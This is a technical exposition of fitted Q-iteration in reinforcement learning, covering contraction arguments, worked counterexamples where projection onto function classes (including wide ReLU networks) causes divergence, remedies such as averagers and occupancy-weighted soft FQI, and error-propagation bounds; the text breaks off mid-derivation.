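# Convergence and Sample Complexity of Fitted Q-Iteration with Wide Two-Layer ReLU Networks

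## Fitted Q-iteration, wide networks and what convergence can mean

Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose sequences of actions to collect reward. It estimates the value of each action in each situation by solving a series of ordinary regression problems, each built from the previous solution. The regression can use decision trees, linear combinations of fixed features or neural networks. Theorists use FQI with neural networks as a simplified model of deep Q-networks (DQN), the algorithm Mnih and colleagues used to train computers to play Atari games.

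### The decision problem

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step of delay. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-function of a policy π, written Q^π(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward from taking a in s and following π afterwards, and Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. The greedy policy for Q*, which picks the action with the largest Q* value in each state, is optimal.

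The Bellman operator T turns one Q-function into another by looking one step ahead:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a' of Q(S', a') ],

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and S' the random next state. Q* satisfies TQ* = Q*, and no other function does.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An engine is good or worn, and the owner can keep or replace it. Keeping a good engine earns 1 and leaves it worn with probability ½. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and gives a good one in the next period. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to keep a good engine and replace a worn one.

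### Why exact iteration works

Value iteration starts from any Q_0 and sets Q_(k+1) = TQ_k. The iterates converge to Q* because T is a contraction in the maximum norm ‖·‖, the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs.

The proof needs one inequality: for two functions f and g of the action, |max f − max g| ≤ max |f − g|. To see this, let a be the action that maximises f. Then max f − max g ≤ f(a) − g(a), because g(a) is at most max g, and swapping f and g covers the other sign. Now apply T to two Q-functions Q and Q'. The rewards cancel, leaving γ times an average, over next states, of differences between maxima. Each difference is at most ‖Q − Q'‖, and averaging cannot enlarge it, so

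‖TQ − TQ'‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q'‖.

Setting Q' = Q* and repeating k times gives ‖Q_k − Q*‖ ≤ γ^k ‖Q_0 − Q*‖. Rawat follows the engine's state values, the maximum of Q over actions. The same run in Q-values looks like this:

| Round | Good, keep | Good, replace | Worn, keep | Worn, replace | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.345 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.500 | 0.200 | −0.500 | 4.810 |
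| 2 | 1.540 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 0.400 | 3.910 |
| 3 | 1.873 | 0.886 | 0.560 | 0.886 | 3.519 |
| 4 | 2.242 | 1.186 | 0.997 | 1.186 | 3.125 |
| Q* | 5.345 | 4.310 | 4.079 | 4.310 | 0 |

The error shrinks by factors of 0.900, 0.813, 0.900 and 0.888, none larger than γ. The greedy policy is optimal from round 2 onwards, because replacing a worn engine then scores 0.400 against 0.380 for keeping it. The values are still far too low at that point. The state values take 59 rounds to come within 0.01 of the truth. At γ = 0.5 this would take 6 rounds, and at γ = 0.99 it would take 847.

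### The algorithm

Exact iteration requires the transition probabilities and a separate number for every state-action pair. FQI replaces both with data and a regression:

1. Set Q_0 to zero everywhere.
2. Draw n state-action pairs (s_i, a_i) from a sampling distribution ν, and record for each the reward r_i and the next state s_i'.
3. Compute the targets y_i = r_i + γ · max over a' of Q_k(s_i', a').
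4. Let Q_(k+1) be the function f in the chosen class that minimises the average of (f(s_i, a_i) − y_i)².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K rounds are complete, then act greedily with respect to Q_K.

The regression estimates TQ_k because the mean of y_i given (s_i, a_i) is exactly (TQ_k)(s_i, a_i). In round 2 of the engine example, a sample of "good, keep" has target 1.9 if the engine stayed good and 1.18 if it wore out. The correct value, (TQ_k)(good, keep), is their average, 1.54. A fit that passes exactly through a single sample gives 1.9 or 1.18 instead.

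*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) named fitted Q-iteration and set it out for a fixed batch of recorded transitions, reused in every round with new targets. In an earlier paper, the three had already described how each refit extends the planning horizon by one step. The first regression predicts the immediate reward, the second predicts the best two-step return, and so on. The idea also drew on Gordon's fitted value iteration, which assumed a known model of the system, and on kernel-based work by Ormoneit and Sen.

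Riedmiller (2005) introduced neural networks to this approach the same year in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*. He sought to fix a problem with online Q-learning, which updates the network after every transition. Changing the weights for one state-action pair also changes the values of others, which can undo earlier learning. Refitting the network on all stored transitions at once constrains those other values during the update. His networks were small, with two hidden layers of five sigmoid neurons, yet 200 random episodes of pole balancing, about 1,200 transitions, were enough to learn a successful controller in all 50 trials.

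DQN is close to this scheme. It keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, and computes the targets from it. Gradient descent trains the main network on transitions from a large memory while the target network stays frozen. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm copies the main network's weights into the target network. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* that each period between these updates is one round of FQI if training reaches the minimum of the loss.

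They also give a statistical reason for the freezing. Without a frozen copy, the expected loss is the squared gap between Q and TQ plus the variance of the target, which depends on the weights being trained. In the engine example, the target for "good, keep" has variance (0.45 · D)², where D is the gap between the values of a good and a worn engine. At Q* this variance is about 0.217. Moving the two state values slightly closer together would lower the loss but take the estimate away from Q*. With a frozen copy, the variance is constant, so minimising the loss means fitting TQ.

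In practice, DQN departs from the model in a few ways. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) describes DQN as fitted value iteration with exact minimisation in each round, but notes that stochastic gradient descent only approximates the minimum. The data also shift as the policy changes, though *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) argues that a large replay memory keeps the sampling distribution nearly constant between target updates, so DQN behaves more like FQI than like online Q-learning. Assuming that the samples are independent is a stronger idealisation. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the dependence among replayed samples in three standard test environments and found that replay reduces it but does not eliminate it.

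### Two-layer ReLU networks

The function class at the centre of the theory is the two-layer network

f(x) = Σ α_i · max(u_i · x, 0), summed over i = 1, …, m.

Here x is a vector of d numbers that encodes a state and an action. Each of the m hidden neurons computes a weighted sum u_i · x and sets it to zero if it is negative, which is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The output f(x) is the sum of the results, weighted by α_i. The network has width m and m(d + 1) parameters. In this form f(0) = 0, but appending a constant coordinate to x removes that restriction.

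A few neurons are enough to represent some functions exactly. The larger of two inputs, max(x_1, x_2), equals max(x_2, 0) − max(−x_2, 0) + max(x_1 − x_2, 0), which is a network of width three. If x has one coordinate for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for the current pair and 0 otherwise, the engine's Q-table fits in a network of width four. Neuron i is then active only for pair i, and α_i is that pair's Q-value. This network has 20 parameters to represent four Q-values, so it is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data exactly.

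Extra width cannot worsen the best available fit, since setting the surplus α_i to zero turns a wide network into any narrower one. But the squared loss is not jointly convex in the weights u_i and α_i, so gradient descent is not automatically guaranteed to find the minimum. Fan and colleagues study deep networks with mostly zero weights and assume that each regression reaches its global minimum. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) instead uses a convex reformulation that is available once m passes a threshold.

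Even the exact minimum may be a bad estimate, because a function flexible enough to match every target also matches the noise. Ernst and colleagues saw this on a noisy one-dimensional control problem, where fully grown trees reproduced the targets exactly but gave a chaotic Q-function, and pruning the trees smoothed it.

### Four claims under one word

"Convergence" in this literature can mean that the optimiser solves each regression, that the sequence Q_0, Q_1, … settles on some function, that it settles at or near Q*, or that the greedy policy earns nearly the optimal reward. None of these implies all the others, as the engine example shows.

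Suppose ν gives the four state-action pairs equal weight, every regression is solved exactly, and the data are unlimited, so there is no sampling noise. Only the function class changes.

The first function class has one value per action and ignores the state. The fit for "keep" averages the rewards 1 and 0.2, so each iteration sets its value to 0.6 + 0.9 · (the larger of the two current values). The values converge to 6 for keeping and 4.9 for replacing. The greedy policy therefore never replaces the engine, and its return from a worn engine is 2.00, compared with an optimal return of 4.31.

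In the next example, the function class requires "good, keep" and "worn, replace" to share one value, and the remaining two pairs to share another. The average rewards are now 0.25 and −0.15, and the iteration converges to 2.5 and 2.1. These values are further from Q* than the previous ones, but the greedy policy is optimal.

Finally, suppose the class contains only multiples of one fixed function, Q = w · φ, with φ equal to 2, 1, 0.5 and 1 on the four pairs in the order of the table above. Least squares gives the update w ← 0.176 + 1.08 w. After 50 rounds the estimate for "good, keep" is about 202, while the true value is 5.345, and the estimate keeps growing. The greedy policy is still optimal from the first round on.

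| Function class | Does the iteration settle? | Largest error in Q | Value lost from a worn engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per action | Yes | 1.92 | 2.31 |
| Two shared values | Yes | 2.84 | 0 |
| Multiples of one shape | No | Grows without limit | 0 |

T is the same contraction in all three cases, but the projection, which replaces TQ with the closest member of the class, differs. In the last case, the projection more than cancels the shrinkage by γ. The regressions don't have to be solved exactly either. If a full table moves only halfway towards its target in every round, each round still multiplies the error by at most 0.95, and the iteration converges to Q*.

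The policies in the second and third cases are optimal only by luck, because the wrong values happen to rank the actions correctly. A small enough error in Q guarantees a good policy, since no action can then be ranked above one that is much better. However, a good policy does not imply that the values are accurate.

The distinction matters in practice too. Ernst and colleagues define convergence as settling, and they prove it for regression methods that average the targets with weights that stay the same from round to round. Totally Randomized Trees, with their structure frozen after the first round, meet that condition. Tree Bagging and Extra-Trees, which rebuild their trees around the new targets each time, do not. On a problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill, with 1,000 episodes of data, the policies after 50 rounds had these average returns:

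| Regression method | Guaranteed to settle? | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Tree Bagging | No | 0.30 |
| Extra-Trees | No | 0.29 |
| Totally Randomized Trees | Yes | 0.18 |
| Optimal policy | – | 0.36 |

The advantage depended on the amount of data. With 100 episodes, Extra-Trees and Totally Randomized Trees were almost level, at 0.12 and 0.11, and Tree Bagging had fallen to −0.09. Still, a convergence guarantee did not reliably predict which method would control the car best.

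The same ambiguity affects stopping rules. One can stop when successive Q-functions barely differ, but this may never happen if the method does not settle. Ernst and colleagues also show that the policy from N rounds of exact iteration loses at most 2γ^N B/(1 − γ)², where B bounds the rewards. For the engine, with B = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this bound requires 73 rounds, whereas the policy was optimal after two. The bound also does not account for regression error, so applying it to FQI assumes that the fitted policy is close to the exact one.

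### What ε measures

Sample-complexity results take the form "n of order ε^(−p) suffices", and the exponent p means little unless the reader knows what ε measures. It may be the policy loss, which is the gap between Q* and Q^π for the final greedy policy π, or the error in the estimate, which is the gap between Q* and Q_K. It may also be a squared error, often the squared gap between Q_(k+1) and TQ_k in a single round.

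The first two are easy to confuse because Q^(π_K), the true value of the greedy policy, looks so much like Q_K, the fitted function. In their introduction, Fan and colleagues describe their result as convergence of the Q-networks to the optimal function, but their main theorem bounds the policy loss. The theorem of Gaur and colleagues also bounds the policy loss. In it, ε is the part of the average policy loss that more samples, rounds and optimisation steps can remove, and the bound has further terms for the limits of the network and of its training.

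The exponent in a sample complexity rate doubles when ε denotes the error instead of the squared error, but the guarantee is equally strong. Suppose the mean squared error of a regression falls as 1/n, so about 100 samples bring it to 0.01. The rate is ε^(−1) if ε is the squared error, 0.01, and ε^(−2) if ε is the typical error, 0.1.

Halgryn and colleagues give rates for both the squared one-round error and the policy loss. Up to logarithmic factors, the squared one-round error falls as n^(−α) with sample size n, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on the smoothness and dimension of the target. The policy loss falls as n^(−α/2), so reaching a policy loss of ε takes about ε^(−2/α) samples. When α = ½, this is about ε^(−4) samples, compared with about ε^(−2) to reach a squared one-round error of ε.

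Two other conventions affect how bounds compare. Some bounds give the number of samples n in a single round, and others give the total over all K rounds. These differ only by a logarithmic factor when K grows like log(1/ε). The error ε is also absolute, while Q-values can be as large as the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 is 1% of the possible range at γ = 0.9 and 0.1% at γ = 0.99.

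## What projecting onto a function class does to the iteration

With unlimited data and an exact minimiser, each regression in FQI returns the member of the class closest to TQ_k:

Q_(k+1) = ΠTQ_k.

Here Π is the projection onto the function class in the norm ‖f‖_ν, the square root of the mean of f(S, A)² under the sampling distribution ν. FQI iterates ΠT, but the convergence proof for value iteration covers only T and uses the maximum norm. Least squares uses ‖·‖_ν instead, and a map that shrinks distances in one norm can stretch them in the other.

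### A class that contains the answer and still diverges

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave a two-state example. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. There is only one action, so a Q-function depends only on the state. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is 0. The function class contains the pairs (w, 2w) for every real w, and w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

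Both states lead to the second, whose current estimate is 2w, so both regression targets equal 2γw. If the two states have equal weight, least squares chooses the w' that minimises

(w' − 2γw)² + (2w' − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w' = 6γw, or w' = (6/5)γw. For γ above 5/6, w grows without limit from any nonzero start. At γ = 0.9 it grows by 8% per round and is 47 times its initial size after 50 rounds. The parameters diverge even though a perfect approximation is available. In an earlier counterexample by Bertsekas, the parameters converged to a poor approximation when a good one was available.

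Which of the two steps is to blame depends on the norm:

| Norm | T multiplies the error by | Π multiplies it by | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | γ | 1.2 | 1.2γ |
| Mean square, equal weights | 1.265γ | 0.949 | 1.2γ |

T contracts the error in the maximum norm, as expected from the theory, but the projection cancels that contraction. In the mean-square norm, the projection does not expand the error, but T does at γ = 0.9.

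The sampling distribution matters as much as the class. If a share p of the samples comes from the first state, the same calculation gives

w' = γw · (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p).

The factor is γ when all samples come from the second state and 2γ when they all come from the first. At γ = 0.9, the iteration diverges when p exceeds one third.

The trouble arises because the target (2γw, 2γw) is outside the class. Realizability guarantees that Q* is in the class, but not that the intermediate targets are. Bellman completeness requires TQ to be in the class for every Q in the class. Π would then leave every target unchanged, so ΠT would equal T. A larger class can be further from complete than a smaller one, because it must also represent the Bellman images of its new members (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025, *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*). In the two-state example,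 the class containing only the zero function is complete. Adding the multiples of (1, 2) destroys completeness, and adding all remaining functions on the two states restores it. Most error bounds for FQI include the inherent Bellman error, which is the worst-case shortfall from completeness.

### When both steps contract in the same norm

One favourable case is evaluating a fixed policy π with samples from its stationary distribution. The operator is then T^π Q = r + γP_π Q, where (P_π Q)(s, a) is the expected value of Q at the next state and the action π takes there. If the pair (S, A) has the stationary distribution, so does the next pair (S', A'). All norms and averages in the proof use this distribution.

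Take two functions Q and Q' with difference Δ. The rewards cancel, so T^π Q − T^π Q' = γP_π Δ. Then

‖P_π Δ‖² = E[(E[Δ(S', A') | S, A])²] ≤ E[Δ(S', A')²] = E[Δ(S, A)²] = ‖Δ‖².

The inequality holds because the square of a mean is at most the mean of the square. The equality after it uses stationarity. So T^π is a contraction with factor γ in the mean-square norm.

The projection never increases distances in this norm, provided the class is closed and convex. Convexity means that the class contains every weighted average of its members. For any function g and any member f of the class, ⟨g − Πg, f − Πg⟩ ≤ 0, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the mean of the product. Otherwise a small step from Πg towards f, which convexity permits, would come closer to g. Now take a second function h. Using this inequality once for g with f = Πh, once for h with f = Πg, and adding the two gives

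‖Πg − Πh‖² ≤ ⟨g − h, Πg − Πh⟩ ≤ ‖g − h‖ · ‖Πg − Πh‖.

Dividing by the last factor gives ‖Πg − Πh‖ ≤ ‖g − h‖. So ΠT^π is a contraction with factor γ and has a single fixed point, and the iteration converges to it from any starting point.

That fixed point is generally not Q^π, but its distance from Q^π is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the distance from Q^π to the class. For linear classes the factor improves to 1/√(1 − γ²), because the error splits into two orthogonal components. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 2.3 instead of 10.

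### Off-policy data and the maximum

The equality E[Δ(S', A')²] = E[Δ(S, A)²] fails for off-policy data, meaning data from some other policy or distribution. In the two-state example with equal weights, the mean square of (w, 2w) is 2.5w² at the sampled states and 4w² at the next states, since the next state is always the second. The ratio is 1.6, and its square root is the 1.265 in the table. If all samples come from the second state, as they do under the stationary distribution, the ratio is 1.

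The maximum in T breaks the same equality even when the data are stationary for the policy that collected them. The difference between max Q and max Q' at the next state is at most the largest |Δ(S', a')| over actions a'. The collecting policy doesn't necessarily choose the action that attains this maximum, so the second moment of Δ at that action can exceed its second moment over the sampled pairs. If the policy takes every action with probability at least p_min in every state, the second moment grows by a factor of at most 1/p_min, and ΠT contracts when γ² < p_min. This condition requires γ below about 0.707 for two equally likely actions and below about 0.316 for ten.

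A problem with one state and two actions shows what can happen beyond that range. The first action earns −0.8 per step and the second 0.2, with γ = 0.9. Always taking the second is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, so Q* = (1, 2). Let the class again be the multiples (w, 2w), which includes Q* at w = 1, and let the data contain both actions equally often. With only one state, its distribution is trivially stationary. The larger of w and 2w is 2w when w is positive and w when it is negative, so least squares gives

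w' = −0.08 + 1.08w for w ≥ 0,
w' = −0.08 + 0.54w for w < 0.

This map has two fixed points, w = 1 and w ≈ −0.174. The correct one, w = 1, is unstable. Starting from Q_0 = 0, FQI produces w = −0.08, −0.123, −0.147 and converges to about −0.174. The greedy policy there always takes the first action, which is worth −8. FQI therefore converges to the worst available policy even though the class contains Q*, the data are unlimited and every regression is exact.

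Recent results on linear Q-learning are consistent with this. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (Van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) cites Mehta and Meyn (2026) for realizable problems in which Q = ΠTQ has several solutions, and Liu and colleagues (2025) for proving convergence to a bounded set, which is weaker than convergence to a point.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, found a condition under which online Q-learning with linear features does converge. Write Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · θ for a vector of features ψ and weights θ. Let Σ_π be the average of ψψᵀ when the data-collecting policy π chooses the actions, and Σ*_π(θ) the same average when the actions are greedy for θ. In the corrected version of the paper, the condition is that some η > 0 satisfies

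Σ_π ≥ 2(1 + η)γ² Σ*_π(θ) for every θ.

The matrix inequality means that, for every vector v, the mean of (ψ · v)² under the collecting policy is at least 2(1 + η)γ² times its mean under greedy actions. With suitable decreasing step sizes, the weights then converge with probability 1, and the limit satisfies Q = ΠTQ, the same fixed-point equation as for FQI.

The proof follows two copies of the averaged learning process from different starting weights and shows that the gap between them shrinks. The factor 2 arises because the greedy action that controls the gap depends on the gap's sign, and the proof bounds the two cases separately.

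Melo and colleagues expect the condition to hold only rarely in practice. If the feature vectors of all actions have the same length, it can hold only for γ below 0.707. The condition is far from necessary for convergence. In the tabular case with two actions taken equally often, it requires γ below 0.5, though tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. In the one-state example it requires γ below 0.56, but with the rewards adjusted to keep Q* = (1, 2), the correct fixed point becomes unstable only when γ exceeds 5/6.

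### Approximators that average

A different remedy keeps the maximum norm and restricts the regression so that every fitted value is a weighted average of the targets, with nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the targets. Changing each target by at most δ then changes each fitted value by at most δ. The fit therefore never expands distances in the maximum norm, so applying T and then the fit is a contraction with factor γ, even with the maximum operator in T. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proved convergence for a class of approximators, usually called averagers, that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the average of the k closest samples.

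The weights explain the earlier examples. In the two-state problem with targets g_1 and g_2, the fitted value in the second state is (2g_1 + 4g_2)/5. Its weights sum to 6/5, the factor that works against the contraction by γ. In the engine example, the iteration converged with the two function classes that made groups of state-action pairs share one value, so each fitted value was a plain average. It diverged with the class of multiples of one fixed shape, where the weights summed to 1.44 at "good, keep".

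If M is an averager and Q̄ is the fixed point of MT, then ‖Q̄ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖MQ* − Q*‖/(1 − γ) in the maximum norm. For the engine with one value per action, averaging Q* changes it by at most 0.633, so the bound is 6.33, while the actual error was 1.92. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a bound of this kind for grouped states and showed that some problems attain it, though they suspected that real applications rarely come close to it.

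Averaging also needs a fixed sampling distribution to ensure convergence. Gordon's *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which the agent chooses between two paths and must learn one shared value for their final steps, which cost 1 and 2. When the agent collects new data with its current policy, it visits the path with the lower estimated cost more often. This changes the shared value, which then changes the estimated ranking of the paths. The shared value oscillates forever under this scheme, but converges with a fixed exploration policy and suitable step sizes.

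Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, extended the averaging idea to infinitely many coefficients and to data from one long trajectory. The operator Φ reconstructs a Q-function from a field of coefficients θ, and the operator K compresses a Q-function back into coefficients by taking weighted averages under the stationary distribution of the data. If neither expands the maximum norm, the map KTΦ contracts with factor γ and has one fixed point θ*. From a trajectory of length n, Wang's two algorithms estimate θ* with a maximum error whose leading term shrinks as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. More data cannot reduce the representation error, which is the distance between Q* and the function reconstructed from θ*.

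One of Wang's applications is a pretrained neural network with all layers frozen except the output weights. The sample complexity then depends on how many distinct activation patterns the last hidden layer has, so thousands of neurons that respond alike count as a few. This benefit for wide networks comes from freezing the hidden layer and replacing the least-squares fit with a stable average, neither of which holds for a network trained end to end on squared loss.

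### Finite-width networks do not form a convex class

The proof that projection never expands distances used convexity, but the set of functions computed by networks of a fixed width is not convex. The average of two networks of width m is a network of width 2m, and in general no narrower network computes it. For example, with one input and no bias, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) each need one neuron, but their average, |x|/2, needs two.

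Suppose we fit width-one networks by least squares at the inputs 1 and −1, with equal weight. One neuron can be active at only one of these points, so the class contains only the value pairs (a, 0) and (0, b). For the target (1, 1), the fits (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so the projection is not unique. It can also expand distances. The target (1.01, 1) projects to (1.01, 0), and (1, 1.01) projects to (0, 1.01). The targets are 0.014 apart and the fits 1.43 apart, a ratio of 101. Replacing 1.01 with values closer to 1 makes the ratio arbitrarily large.

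This alone can stop FQI from converging, even in the favourable case. Let the inputs 1 and −1 be two states that lead to each other, with one action and a reward of 1 in each. The stationary distribution gives them equal weight, and at γ = 0.9 both have value 10. From the estimate (a, 0) with a positive, the targets are 1 and 1 + 0.9a, so the best width-one network outputs 0 at the first state and matches the target at the second. The next iteration does the reverse. The estimates end up alternating between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and ΠT has no fixed point. The same failure occurs at every γ above 0. With two neurons, the network can represent every function on these states, and FQI converges to (10, 10).

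Width helps here. A sufficiently wide network can match any targets at the sampled inputs, so the set of values it can take at those inputs is convex. In the limit of infinite width with bounded total weight, the function class itself is convex. Van der Laan and Kallus note that their projection argument covers such convex network classes but not ordinary finite-width networks.

### What width cannot repair

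Matching the targets at the sampled inputs does not determine the network's predictions elsewhere, and the next round computes its targets from predictions at the next states. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c · f(x) for every c > 0, since scaling the input scales every neuron's output by the same factor. It is therefore linear along any ray from the origin, however many neurons it has.

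Suppose the data contain a single transition from x = 0.5 to x' = 1, with one action and reward 0, and the true value is 0 everywhere. The target is γf(1) = 2γf(0.5), and any network can fit one target exactly. Each round therefore performs

f(0.5) ← 2γ f(0.5),

which diverges for γ above 1/2 at every width. At γ = 0.9 the estimate grows about 127,000-fold in 20 rounds. An iteration that starts at exactly zero stays there, but a small initial value or an error in one recorded reward is enough to set off the growth.

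This is the two-state example with all samples from the first state. If the two states are placed at inputs 0.5 and 1, the outputs of any bias-free ReLU network, whatever its width, are a multiple of (1, 2). Sampling both states equally often then gives the factor 1.2γ again, so the iteration can diverge even with unlimited data and unlimited width.

A bias, which is equivalent to appending a constant coordinate to the input, takes the two points off a common ray. The inputs become (0.5, 1) and (1, 1), and networks that agree at the first can disagree at the second. What happens next depends on which fitting network the training selects. Suppose it selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A neuron contributes most to the output at (0.5, 1), relative to the size of its weights, when its input weights point in that direction, so all active neurons in the selected network do.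 The value at (1, 1) is then the value at (0.5, 1) times the ratio

(0.5 · 1 + 1 · 1)/(0.5² + 1²) = 1.2.

The iteration still diverges for γ above 5/6, at any width. Appending a larger constant c brings the ratio closer to 1, and at γ = 0.9 the iteration is stable once c exceeds √2. The encoding of the input and the selection among fitting networks decide the outcome here, and the number of neurons does not affect it. (In the kernel limit of very wide networks, the kernel determines how values carry over between inputs in a similar way.)

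Many analyses and implementations clip estimates to the range that Q-values can occupy. If rewards are between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, that range is −10 to 10. In the single-transition example with a small positive start, clipping makes f(1) grow until it reaches 10 and stay there, while f(0.5) settles at 9. Both true values are 0, so the iteration no longer diverges, but it converges to almost the largest error the range allows. Clipping can still be useful in a proof that controls the error by other means. For example, Wang describes a method by Chen and colleagues that combines truncation with a target network and has finite-sample guarantees for linear Q-learning.

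### Changing the norm of the regression

Some recent work assumes stability. Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, study projected value iteration on deterministic, undiscounted problems such as route planning. They acknowledge that the iteration does not converge in general, introduce an assumption that guarantees convergence, and report experiments in which the assumption holds. With this assumption, their analysis can separate the error due to the limited function class from the error due to sampling.

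Van der Laan and Kallus instead change the norm in which the regression projects. For the evaluation of a fixed policy π, they weight the squared errors so that the sampling distribution becomes a discounted occupancy of π. This is the distribution of the pair one reaches by starting from a distribution ξ, following π, and stopping with probability 1 − β at each step. It satisfies

μ_β = (1 − β)ξ + β · (distribution of the next pair when the current pair has distribution μ_β).

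Because the second term gives the next pair's distribution weight β in μ_β, the mean of Δ(S', A')² is at most 1/β times the mean of Δ(S, A)². This bound replaces the equality that failed, so T^π contracts with factor γ/√β in this norm, which is below 1 whenever β > γ². Projecting onto a convex class in the same norm preserves the contraction. Setting β = γ gives a factor of √γ, or 0.949 at γ = 0.9.

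In the two-state example with β = 0.9 and starts divided evenly between the states, the occupancy is 0.05 on the first state and 0.95 on the second. Multiplying their squared errors by 0.1 and 1.9 reduces the growth factor from 1.08 to 0.912 without changing the targets or the function class. Reweighting requires the ratio between the occupancy and the sampling distribution, which is generally unknown, and data wherever the occupancy has mass. The single-transition example fails the second condition because its data contain no sample from x' = 1 to reweight.

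Control is harder, since the right occupancy belongs to the optimal policy and the maximum makes T nonlinear. In the soft FQI paper, van der Laan and Kallus replace the maximum over actions with

τ · log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and τ > 0 a temperature. As τ falls to 0 this approaches the maximum. Unlike the maximum, it is differentiable. At the solution Q*_τ of the soft problem, the derivative of the soft Bellman operator is γP_π for the soft-optimal policy π. Close to Q*_τ, soft FQI therefore behaves like evaluation of one fixed policy, and it contracts in that policy's occupancy norm with a factor near √γ.

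This contraction holds only within a local region. The theorem assumes that the function class is convex and compact, that it contains Q*_τ, and that a small mean-square difference between two functions in the class forces a small maximum difference. It does not require Bellman completeness. The region's radius shrinks as τ^(1/a), where the exponent a, between 0 and 1, describes how tightly the mean-square difference controls the maximum difference.

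Temperature annealing extends the result to arbitrary starting points. At a high enough temperature, the update contracts over the whole class up to approximation error. The algorithm starts at such a temperature and lowers τ in steps, using each result as the next starting point and estimating new weights at every temperature. With a uniform reference policy, Q*_τ moves by at most γ log|A|/(1 − γ) per unit of temperature, where |A| is the number of actions, so small enough steps keep the estimate inside the region where the result applies at the next temperature. At a low temperature, the algorithm can switch to the ordinary maximum and estimate new weights after every round. It then converges to Q* if Q* is in the class and near-ties between the best two actions are rare enough.

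The class must also approximate the soft solutions during annealing, as the one-state example shows. Weighting by the occupancy of the optimal policy makes the correct fixed point w = 1 stable. But at high temperatures the soft solution approaches the Q-function of the uniform policy, (−3.5, −2.5), which differs from every multiple of (1, 2) by at least 1.5 in some coordinate. Annealing from zero makes w negative in the first round. A negative w gives the first action the higher value, and that action's negative reward then dominates the weighted fit, so w stays negative at every later temperature. It ends near −3.6, and the final policy takes the wrong action.

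Van der Laan and Kallus test occupancy weighting and annealing separately on small random problems whose function class contains the relevant solutions but is not Bellman complete. On a six-state problem, unweighted projection fell into a cycle of period two, while occupancy weighting converged. On a ten-state problem, running directly at the low temperature failed from 190 of 4,096 starting points, while annealing succeeded from all of them. With estimated weights and 20,000 samples, weighted annealing reached the target in every dataset of the six-state problem, and unweighted annealing reached it in none. On the ten-state problem without annealing, unweighted FQI was reliable, but fully weighted FQI succeeded in only 6% of datasets.

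They also tested a variant of the cart-pole balancing task with four continuous state coordinates, 64 fixed random features and 25,000 transitions per dataset. To reduce the variance of the estimated weights, they raised them to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means the full correction that the theory prescribes. The change in discounted return relative to no weighting, over 100 datasets, was:

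| Power applied to the weights | Change in return |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.37 |
| 0.2 | +5.14 |
| 0.5 | +6.88 |
| 1 | −16.17 |

Partial weighting helped, but the full estimated correction did much worse than unweighted regression. The contraction argument requires exact weights, and with 25,000 transitions, noise in the estimated weights hurt more than the better norm helped.

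## How one-step errors become policy error, and the two conditions that bound it

The remedies so far change the regression so that the iteration converges. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) instead bounds the loss of the final policy by the regression errors of the individual rounds. The bound holds even if the Q-functions oscillate forever, because the proof does not require ΠT to contract. It is useful only if the data cover the states that policies can reach and the function class can fit the Bellman images of its own functions.

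### From regression errors to the error in Q_K

The error of round k is the function

ε_k = TQ_(k−1) − Q_k.

The one-step error includes every source of difference between the fit and its target: the limits of the function class, sampling noise and imperfect optimisation. Gaur and colleagues define it the same way.

The maximum in T makes these errors hard to follow from round to round, so the proof replaces T with the linear operators P_π, which average Q over the next state and action under π. Since the maximum over actions is at least the value of π's action,

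TQ ≥ r + γP_π Q for every policy π,

with equality if π is greedy for Q. Write P* for the operator of the optimal policy and P_k for that of π_k, the greedy policy for Q_k. Because Q* = TQ*, the error after round k is Q* − Q_k = TQ* − TQ_(k−1) + ε_k. Bounding TQ_(k−1) from below with the optimal policy, and TQ* from below with π_(k−1), gives

Q* − Q_k ≤ γP*(Q* − Q_(k−1)) + ε_k,
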